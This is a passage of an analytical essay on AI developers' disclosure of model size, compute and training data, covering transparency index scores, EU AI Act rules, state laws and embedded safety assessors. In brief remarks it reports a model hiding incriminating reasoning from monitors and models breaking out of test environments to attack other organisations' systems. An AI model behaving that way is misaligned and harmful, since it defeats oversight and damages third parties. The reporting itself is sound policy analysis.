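DeepSeek is the clearest exception, because it sells access to its models and still published the figures. It reported that V3 has 671 billion parameters (37 billion active) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens using about 2.8 million chip-hours. R1, which it built on V3 the following month, probably pushed OpenAI to show more of o3-mini's reasoning, so publishing the architecture and compute had evidently not stopped DeepSeek from competing.

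## What the reports share and where they differ

The table compares the main reports covered so far and adds OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). A dash means the developer's account of training leaves out the item.

| Model | Architecture and size | Hardware | Training compute | Dataset | Training method | Safety testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | Full design; 175 billion parameters | V100 chips, no number | 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP | Five sources with shares; 300 billion tokens | Detailed settings | Section on misuse and bias |
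| GPT-4 (2023) | Transformer; no size | Azure supercomputer | Relative only | Kinds of source | Outline | System card of about 60 pages |
| PaLM 2 (2023) | Transformer; smaller than PaLM | TPU v4, no number | More than PaLM | Kinds of text | Outline | Tests for toxicity and bias |
| Gemini 1.0 (2023) | Transformer; size of Nano only | TPU types, pods and failures | – | Kinds of text and media | Outline | Chapter on responsible deployment |
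| Claude 3 (2024) | No size | Cloud providers | – | Kinds of source | Outline | Tests for harmful replies and severe risks |
| Llama 3 (2024) | Full design; 405 billion parameters | Up to 16,384 H100 chips | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 15.6 trillion tokens; shares by subject | Detailed settings | Chapter on safety |
| gpt-oss (2025) | Full design; 116.8 billion parameters | H100 chips, no number | 2.1 million chip-hours | "Trillions of tokens"; main subjects | Outline | Tests on versions trained for misuse |
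| Claude Fable 5 (2026) | – | – | – | Kinds of source | Outline | Most of a 319-page card |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | – | – | – | "Diverse datasets" | Outline | Nearly all of the card |
| Gemini 4 Argon (2026) | No size | TPUs | – | Kinds of source | Outline | 217-page report |

GPT-3 is the only closed model here whose developer published its size and training compute. Llama 3 and gpt-oss have open weights.

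No developer of the later models in the table listed its data sources with the share of each, not even Meta for Llama 3. Companies with such different businesses probably share a reason for withholding this information, and copyright is the most likely one. Wan and colleagues also cite the lawsuits as a reason for companies to say little about training data.

OpenAI's descriptions of its data have become even shorter. The *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) listed public web data, data from partners, and material from users, trainers and researchers. The GPT-6 Astra card, published nine months later, mentions only "diverse datasets" and filtering to reduce personal information, although OpenAI says somewhat more in a separate summary that EU law requires. The old list was too general to help a rival or an attacker, so neither competition nor safety explains why OpenAI dropped it.

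In the same card, OpenAI is frank about the model's behaviour. It reports, for example, that Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, which makes the model harder to monitor.

### How the Transparency Index works

The Transparency Index measures disclosure with 100 yes-or-no questions about each company's main model, giving one point for each yes. The 2023 edition had 32 questions about the resources used to build the model, 33 about the model itself and 35 about its distribution and use. Two researchers score every question separately and then settle their disagreements. Their initial scores matched on 85% of questions in 2023 and 89% in 2025. Companies can contest their scores before publication.

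Each question has a written standard. Under the original rules, a developer got the point for data size only if it gave the amount to at least one significant figure, so "trillions of tokens" would not have counted. For hardware, it had to give both the type and the number of chips.

Bommasani and colleagues scored ten companies in the first edition, in October 2023. These are some of the results for four of them:

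| Topic | GPT-4 | PaLM 2 | Claude 2 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 100% | 80% | 80% | 60% |
| Risks | 57% | 29% | 29% | 57% |
| Data | 20% | 20% | 0% | 40% |
| Compute | 14% | 14% | 0% | 57% |

OpenAI earned all five points for capabilities, including one for tests that outsiders could reproduce. The researchers therefore did not share the view in the Falcon paper that GPT-4's scores could not be checked.

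Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI* (2024), which scores GPT-4 again for the second edition, breaks down the low percentages. GPT-4 received 14% for compute, one point out of seven, because OpenAI disclosed that the hardware belonged to Microsoft's Azure. It received 20% for data, two points out of ten, because OpenAI described how it curated its data and filtered out harmful material. The researchers justified eleven of the zeros on data and compute by quoting the refusal in the GPT-4 report.

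Anthropic scored zero on both data and compute. It disclosed the least of the four companies in these areas, although most of the criticism in 2023 was about OpenAI.

### Why the averages do not show a trend

The average score was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method both times, so the scores don't necessarily show that companies became much more open and then less so. The table gives the scores of all 13 companies in the 2025 edition, along with any earlier scores.

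| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | | | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | | | 26 |
| Mistral | | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | | | 14 |
| xAI | | | 14 |

For the first Foundation Model Transparency Index, in 2023, the researchers searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) asked companies to submit reports, which could include facts they had not published before. On average, the companies gave new information on 16.6 questions, which raised their scores by 14.2 points. Without it, the average score would have been about 44.

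AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, and OpenAI were each scored on the same model as in 2023. AI21's score rose by 50 points and OpenAI's by one. AI21 released useful information, including its model's training compute, but its jump shows that a score can depend as much on a company's willingness to answer a questionnaire as on its reports.

For 2025, Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the 100 questions, changed 36 and left nine unchanged. Many questions became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point by describing in general terms what its model could do, but now it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. A company that published the same facts as the year before could therefore lose points.

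The set of companies changed too. In 2024 the Index covered only companies that agreed to submit a report. In 2025 the researchers contacted 23 companies, of which only 7 agreed, and wrote reports for six others from public information. The four companies new to the Index averaged only 21.5.

The nine companies scored in both years averaged 55 in 2024 and 49 in 2025, a fall of 6 points. The published averages fell by 17 points, so most of that fall comes from the change in which companies were scored. The 6-point fall is itself partly due to stricter questions, but it would have been larger without IBM's gain of 31 points, which partly offset large losses at Meta and Mistral.

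Some companies disclosed less than before on questions that stayed the same. OpenAI had named Azure as its computing provider for GPT-4 but named no provider for o3, the model scored in 2025. AI21 gave the size of its training data in 2024 but not in 2025.

The edition of December 2025 is the most recent, so the Index has not yet scored Muse Spark, GPT-6 or Gemini 4.

### What the scores leave out

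Google, OpenAI, Amazon, Mistral, Midjourney and xAI scored zero on basic model information in 2025, according to Bommasani and colleagues. One of the category's four questions covers a model's size, architecture, components, and types of input and output, and a company gets the point only if it discloses all of them. Google got no credit for disclosing that Gemini 2.5 is a sparse mixture of experts. A company that scored zero answered none of the four questions fully, but it may still have disclosed some of the information.

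The Index also gives companies no credit for figures that readers must calculate themselves. Only IBM and Writer, an American company that sells AI to businesses, got the point for training compute. Meta did not, although readers can estimate Llama 4's training compute from the parameter and token counts on its model card.

Every question counts equally, so a company gets as much for publishing its terms of use as for publishing its training compute. OpenAI earned at most 3 of the 34 points for the resources used to build its model, and nearly all of its 35 points came from other topics. The total score is therefore a poor guide to the items that the GPT-4 report withheld. The scores for separate topics are more informative:

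| Topic, 2025 | OpenAI o3 | Google Gemini 2.5 | Anthropic Claude 4 | Meta Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size and makeup of the data | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| Compute | 0% | 11% | 0% | 22% |
| Model information | 0% | 0% | 25% | 75% |
| Risks | 60% | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Safeguards in the model | 80% | 40% | 80% | 0% |

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the most about risks and safeguards and almost nothing about how they built their models. Meta did nearly the opposite. A high score for openness about safety therefore doesn't imply a high score for openness about training, or vice versa.

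The five developers whose main models had open weights averaged 50 points in 2025, and the eight with closed models averaged 35. IBM and AI21 account for the whole difference, since the other three open developers, Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, averaged 30 and were all in the lower half of the ranking. The median score was 32 for open developers and 37 for closed ones.

Wan and colleagues argue that the wide range of scores reflects how much each company values transparency, because the industry's incentives neither force companies to disclose nor prevent them. IBM shows that a large company can answer nearly every question, but IBM and Writer risked less by disclosing. IBM put the whole cost of its model at $10 million, including $2 million for the final pre-training run. Writer gave a figure of $7 million to $8 million, while GPT-4 had cost more than $100 million. IBM and Writer also sell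 mainly to businesses, which may ask what is in a model before they buy it. Incentives therefore probably explain more of the range than Wan and colleagues allow.

### Did other companies follow OpenAI?

Falcon and Kambhampati predicted in 2023 that others would follow OpenAI's example. Google and Meta, which had published model details before March 2023, have since stopped doing so for their strongest models. This matches the prediction, but it doesn't show that OpenAI caused the change.

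Anthropic already had a policy of not publishing capabilities research before the GPT-4 report, and Amazon had not been open about its models to begin with. In 2023, Amazon scored 0 of the 32 points for disclosing the resources used to build its model.

Meta withheld the details of its main model only in 2026, when it was preparing to sell access to the model. Mistral, a French company, made a similar change. Its points for resources fell from 15 in 2024, when the Index scored it for an open-weight model, to zero in 2025, when the Index scored it for a closed one. Each company became more secretive when it closed its main model. If OpenAI's example had been the main cause, both would probably have changed soon after March 2023.

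The timing doesn't rule out a slower influence, though. When Meta stopped publishing the size of its main model, its largest American rivals had been withholding theirs for years. Meta might have hesitated longer if it had been the first to do so.

Google is the company most likely to have imitated OpenAI, since it withheld PaLM 2's details only eight weeks after the GPT-4 report. It later gave much the same reasons as OpenAI, telling the Index in 2025 that compute and parameter figures could "give competitors an idea of our proprietary approach" and help "bad actors" work out more. But these reasons are obvious, and Google could have thought of them independently. The success of ChatGPT, which came before the GPT-4 report, also gave Google its own motive to withhold details.

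OpenAI's and Anthropic's disclosures are alike. Wan and colleagues found that the two companies got the same result on 85 of the 100 questions in 2025. Their total scores differ by 11 points, so they could have matched on at most 89 questions. Both belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but the researchers knew of no evidence that it coordinates what its members disclose.

Similarity alone is weak evidence of who copied whom. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, and xAI matched on 88 questions, largely because both disclosed so little. Any two companies with 14 points each must match on at least 72. OpenAI and Anthropic also have similar products, customers and legal risks, which could lead them to make the same choices independently.

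The clearest borrowing from the GPT-4 report is its system card, whose name Anthropic and xAI later adopted. Even in this case, other companies had their own reasons to publish such documents, because governments had asked them to report on their models' risks.

Companies respond to one another's disclosures, as OpenAI probably did with o3-mini after DeepSeek's R1, and as Anthropic did when it published its own curve in response to OpenAI's loss record. One company's secrecy could plausibly affect another's too.

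Overall, competition after ChatGPT explains the changes better than imitation does.

Google's drafts of the PaLM 2 report could show whether OpenAI's example influenced the decision to leave out the parameter count. It probably did if a draft from February 2023 included the count and someone removed it after March 14, when OpenAI published the GPT-4 report, but not if the count was already missing in February.

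Outsiders could run another test without Google's help. The Index began seven months after the GPT-4 report, so it has no earlier scores. Researchers could apply the Index's 2023 questions to older models, such as GPT-3, PaLM, Chinchilla and the first ChatGPT, using only what was public when each came out. If scores were already falling before March 2023, the GPT-4 report continued a decline that had other causes. The first ChatGPT, which OpenAI released four months before GPT-4, would probably score low.

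## Disclosure required by law or given to outside assessors

Developers chose what to include in the reports covered so far. Since August 2025, the European Union has required them to document how they build their models, including most of the details OpenAI withheld about GPT-4. Only a regulator is entitled to the exact figures, and it must keep them confidential.

### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act has rules for general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), the rules took effect on August 2, 2025, but the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises developers, could not enforce them until a year later. Developers generally have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale when the rules took effect. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4 from its API more than nine months before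 that deadline, so it may never have to document the model.

Developers can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, as OpenAI and Anthropic have done. The code's *Transparency Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) comes with a *Model Documentation Form* that specifies who may see each entry in the technical documentation. The table combines these access rules with the separate summary of training data that developers must publish.

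| Withheld item | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Architecture | General description and main design choices | Same | About 20 words | Nothing |
| Size | Parameter count to two significant figures | One of eight ranges | Same range | Nothing |
| Hardware | Chip type, chip-days and length of the run | Rough length of the run | Nothing | Nothing |
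| Training compute | FLOP to two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing | Nothing |
| Dataset construction | Token count to two significant figures; collection and filtering | Token count to one significant figure; same descriptions | Kinds of source and processing | Summary with a very broad size range |
| Training method | About 400 words, plus 200 on the reasons for the main choices | Same | Nothing | Nothing |

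If the reported figures for GPT-4 are right, OpenAI would have told the AI Office that the model had 1.8 trillion parameters, while a company building a product on GPT-4 would have seen only a tick next to "more than 1 trillion".

The AI Office could also check a developer's figures against each other, using the rule that training takes 6 FLOP per parameter per token. For GPT-4, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP and 13 trillion tokens give about 270 billion active parameters. That is far below 1.8 trillion, so either the model is a mixture of experts or one of the numbers is wrong.

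The form covers the energy used in training and the "methods and resources" used to annotate data, so regulators can get some of what Luccioni wanted in 2023. It does not cover each source's share of the training data, which the GPT-3 paper reported in 2020. A regulator with a completed form would therefore know less about a model's data mixture than a reader of that paper did.

Companies building on a model should receive their part of the form without asking. The AI Office must request its part, state the legal basis and purpose of the request, and ask only for what it strictly needs. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, the office can then demand further information and, if the answers are insufficient, evaluate the model.

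The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August 2026. In *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. One set of requests concerned safety and security. Another went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or taken part in informal talks. The Commission has not named the companies that received the safety questions, and outsiders don't know whether any developer has had to hand over a parameter count.

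The most prominent EU cases so far concern cyberattacks by AI models, not disclosure. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, citing Bloomberg, reports that the Commission may open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January because their models broke out of test environments and attacked other organisations' systems. A Commission spokesperson said it had only requested information so far.

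### The published summaries of training data

The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains that developers must publicly name the large public datasets they used and describe their other sources, including web pages, user data and AI-generated text. They do not have to give the exact mixture, and they report the amount of text by choosing one of three ranges: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The duty also covers open models, and the fine for breaking it can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

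For the first year, the largest developers mostly ignored this duty. Tech Policy Press reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that OpenAI, Google and xAI had still not published summaries by March 2026. Google's summary for Gemini 3 Pro is dated July 2, more than seven months after the model's launch. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before the AI Office could start enforcing the rules. The threat of fines seems to have prompted Google and OpenAI to publish.

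The next table compares OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) and Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026).

| | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro family | Claude Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens | More than 10 trillion tokens |
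| Named dataset | Common Crawl | None | Common Crawl |
| Websites crawled | Kinds of site | Kinds of site | Kinds of site |
| User data | ChatGPT and Codex, depending on users' settings | Google products, including chats in the Gemini apps | Chats that users allowed or sent as feedback; staff use of internal models |
| AI-generated data | From GPT-5.4, 5.5 and 5.6, and from internal and third-party models | From Gemini 3 models and possibly internal ones | From unnamed models, some of them Anthropic's own |
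| Other sources | Work by professionals and vendors | Google's business operations and staff | "Acquired physical texts" |
| Latest data | August 6, 2026 | January 2025 | July 2026 |

Anthropic's "physical texts" are presumably printed books that it scanned. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra is not a modified version of an earlier model, and that the company was still collecting training data for it up to four weeks before its release. By comparison, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 seven months before releasing it.

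Other entries are puzzling. OpenAI says the crawled data dates from about March 2013 onwards, more than two years before the company was founded. Either someone else collected the oldest material, or the date refers to when the pages were published.

The size ranges reveal almost nothing. Maynard, who compares the summaries on a personal website, notes that GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and an open model with 3 billion parameters all fall into the top range. GPT-4 would have too, if the reported figure of 13 trillion tokens is correct.

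The most serious gap is the list of websites. According to a footnote in the Commission's notice, the template requires developers to list the top 10% of domain names by amount of content. OpenAI instead mentioned "document-hosting and sharing services" and "region-specific portals", and Google and Anthropic were about as vague. A newspaper can't tell from this whether any of the three companies used its articles. The developers may have a defence, because the notice also allows them to give the list "in a summarised narrative form". The Commission could remove the ambiguity by publishing an example of an acceptable answer.

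Researchers at the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin grade the summaries for transparency and usefulness. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) describes the method. The lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* lists 80 summaries and gives GPT-6 Astra a C+ and a D+, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Pleias, a small French developer, got an A+ for both. It trains on openly available data, so it has less to lose by naming its sources, but its summary shows that a developer can fill in the template properly.

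In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the websites it crawled. Developers that named Common Crawl did not say which version they used. The collection changes with each new crawl, so without the version, outsiders can't look up which pages were available for training.

The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks should have a summary but apparently don't. The true number may be lower, since the list includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google's summary covers by name. The list also includes gpt-oss, which OpenAI released three days after the rules took effect. Even with the crude ranges, a summary for gpt-oss would let readers know whether OpenAI's "trillions of tokens" meant more or less than 10 trillion.

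### Laws in American states

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers to publish information on their training data, including the sources and owners of the datasets and the number of data points. It applies to systems released since the start of 2022, including GPT-4.

The law requires only a "high-level summary", and the first filings by OpenAI and Anthropic describe their data in broad terms without details of individual datasets, according to PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026). Johnston argues in *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?* that Anthropic didn't take the law seriously. He thought the company's filing looked entirely AI-generated, partly because its headings and bullet points resembled Claude's usual style. An AI-written filing can be accurate, so this is weak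 evidence of carelessness, and the lack of detail is a better reason to complain.

xAI sued California in December 2025 to block the law, arguing among other things that it would force the company to give away trade secrets. A federal judge refused in March 2026 to suspend the law during the case. If filings as general as OpenAI's and Anthropic's are enough to comply, xAI has little to fear for its secrets.

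Three other state laws are mainly about safety. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) describes the duties in California and New York, and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes the audits in Illinois.

| Law | In force from | Main duties for large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers |
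| New York, RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Start of 2027 | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit from 2028 |

A safety framework is a developer's plan for testing for severe risks and responding to them. A developer can publish one and report every incident without disclosing a model's size, compute or data. An auditor in Illinois might need some of these details to check whether a developer follows its framework, but sharing them with the auditor would not make them public.

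Under SB 53, a model counts as a frontier model only if its developer used more than 10^26 operations to train it. Developers know whether a model is above that threshold, but the public usually doesn't. Kaplan's statement that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP suggests that many well-known models may fall below it. The law applies to any developer that has trained at least one model above the threshold, but some duties, such as publishing a report when releasing a model, depend on whether that particular model is above it.

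### Assessors inside the companies

In 2023 OpenAI planned to share further details of GPT-4 with third parties who would advise it on how much to publish. Nobody is publicly known to have received those details under that plan. Outside testers got access to the model, but even ARC could not fine-tune it.

Outside assessors began to get much more access in 2026. For a review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR read five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of METR's questions (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the full chains of thought that OpenAI hides from users.

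In October Anthropic went further and gave six METR employees laptops, office space and access to internal tools similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can still remove some information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and certain details of model architecture. METR may then tell readers that information was removed and whether it thinks the removal was justified, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Other evaluators get less access. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, does narrower reviews and needs Anthropic's permission to publish the results.

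Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains why the company told METR things it would not tell the public. Some information could help malicious people, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". Anthropic therefore wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish their conclusions. OpenAI proposed something similar in 2023, but its third parties were supposed to advise on disclosure, while Anthropic's evaluators are judging its safety.

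OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, announced agreements with four organisations. Each organisation's access depends on its task. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes a list of materials they might see, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are investigating whether models try to undermine the methods developers use to align and control them, and whether OpenAI would notice (Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026)). METR is examining alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire is studying models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes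 a six-week review of the tests OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour after post-training.

The assessors can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo also secured the right to publicly explain the limits OpenAI placed on its work. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but argued that OpenAI fell short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees. That seems right, since an employee's access doesn't usually end after six weeks or cover only one question.

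OpenAI now does much more to honour its 2023 commitment to independent auditing. It has made less visible progress on its promise to seek advice about disclosure, because none of the four organisations is tasked with advising it on what to publish.

### Telling assessors but not the public

Confidential disclosure addresses both reasons OpenAI gave in 2023 for withholding details, competition and safety. Rivals and people planning an attack can't use a figure that only the AI Office has seen, but a regulator can still use it, for instance to check whether a model is above a legal compute threshold.

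Assessors could also answer some questions that readers of system cards cannot. If METR knows how much compute Anthropic used for each Claude model, it could work out how much of the recent acceleration in the models' abilities came from larger training runs, and publish the answer without the compute figures. An assessor with access to the training data could search it for test questions and publish the overlap for each benchmark. This would be more reliable than any check outsiders could do on GPT-4, but none of the tasks announced for assessors at OpenAI includes such a search.

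The main weakness of the company arrangements is that the developer picks the assessors and decides what they may examine. An assessor that hopes to be invited again has a reason to soften its criticism. Anthropic reduced this problem by giving up its veto over METR's reports, but it can still decide whom to invite next year. Whittlestone's 2023 objection that companies should not make such decisions alone therefore still applies to these arrangements. It applies less to the EU rules, because the law determines who receives the figures. But if the AI Office never asks for a parameter count, or asks and misses an error, the public has no way to find out.

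A confidential filing in Brussels also does not directly help people who need to see the details themselves. According to the Commission's notice, public summaries of training data help copyright holders enforce their rights, people protect their personal data, companies judge whether a model's data is diverse enough, researchers study its limitations, and customers understand how developers use their data.

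Researchers also lose something when developers disclose figures only to a regulator. The Chinchilla guideline is an example of what the whole field can learn from published figures. A regulator with the same figures would have had no reason to look for a better way to train language models. Whether this counts against secrecy depends on whether faster progress is desirable.

The arguments for disclosing a model's size and training compute only in confidence are fairly strong, because the people who most need exact figures are regulators, assessors and rivals. The same arguments are much weaker for training data sources, because millions of people and companies have a legal interest in their contents.

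Both kinds of secrecy also become harder to defend as a model ages. The EU form sets no date for publishing a developer's confidential entries, and neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced a date for publishing what its assessors see. A rule requiring publication a few years after a model's withdrawal would do developers little harm and would give researchers a reliable history of how the models were built.
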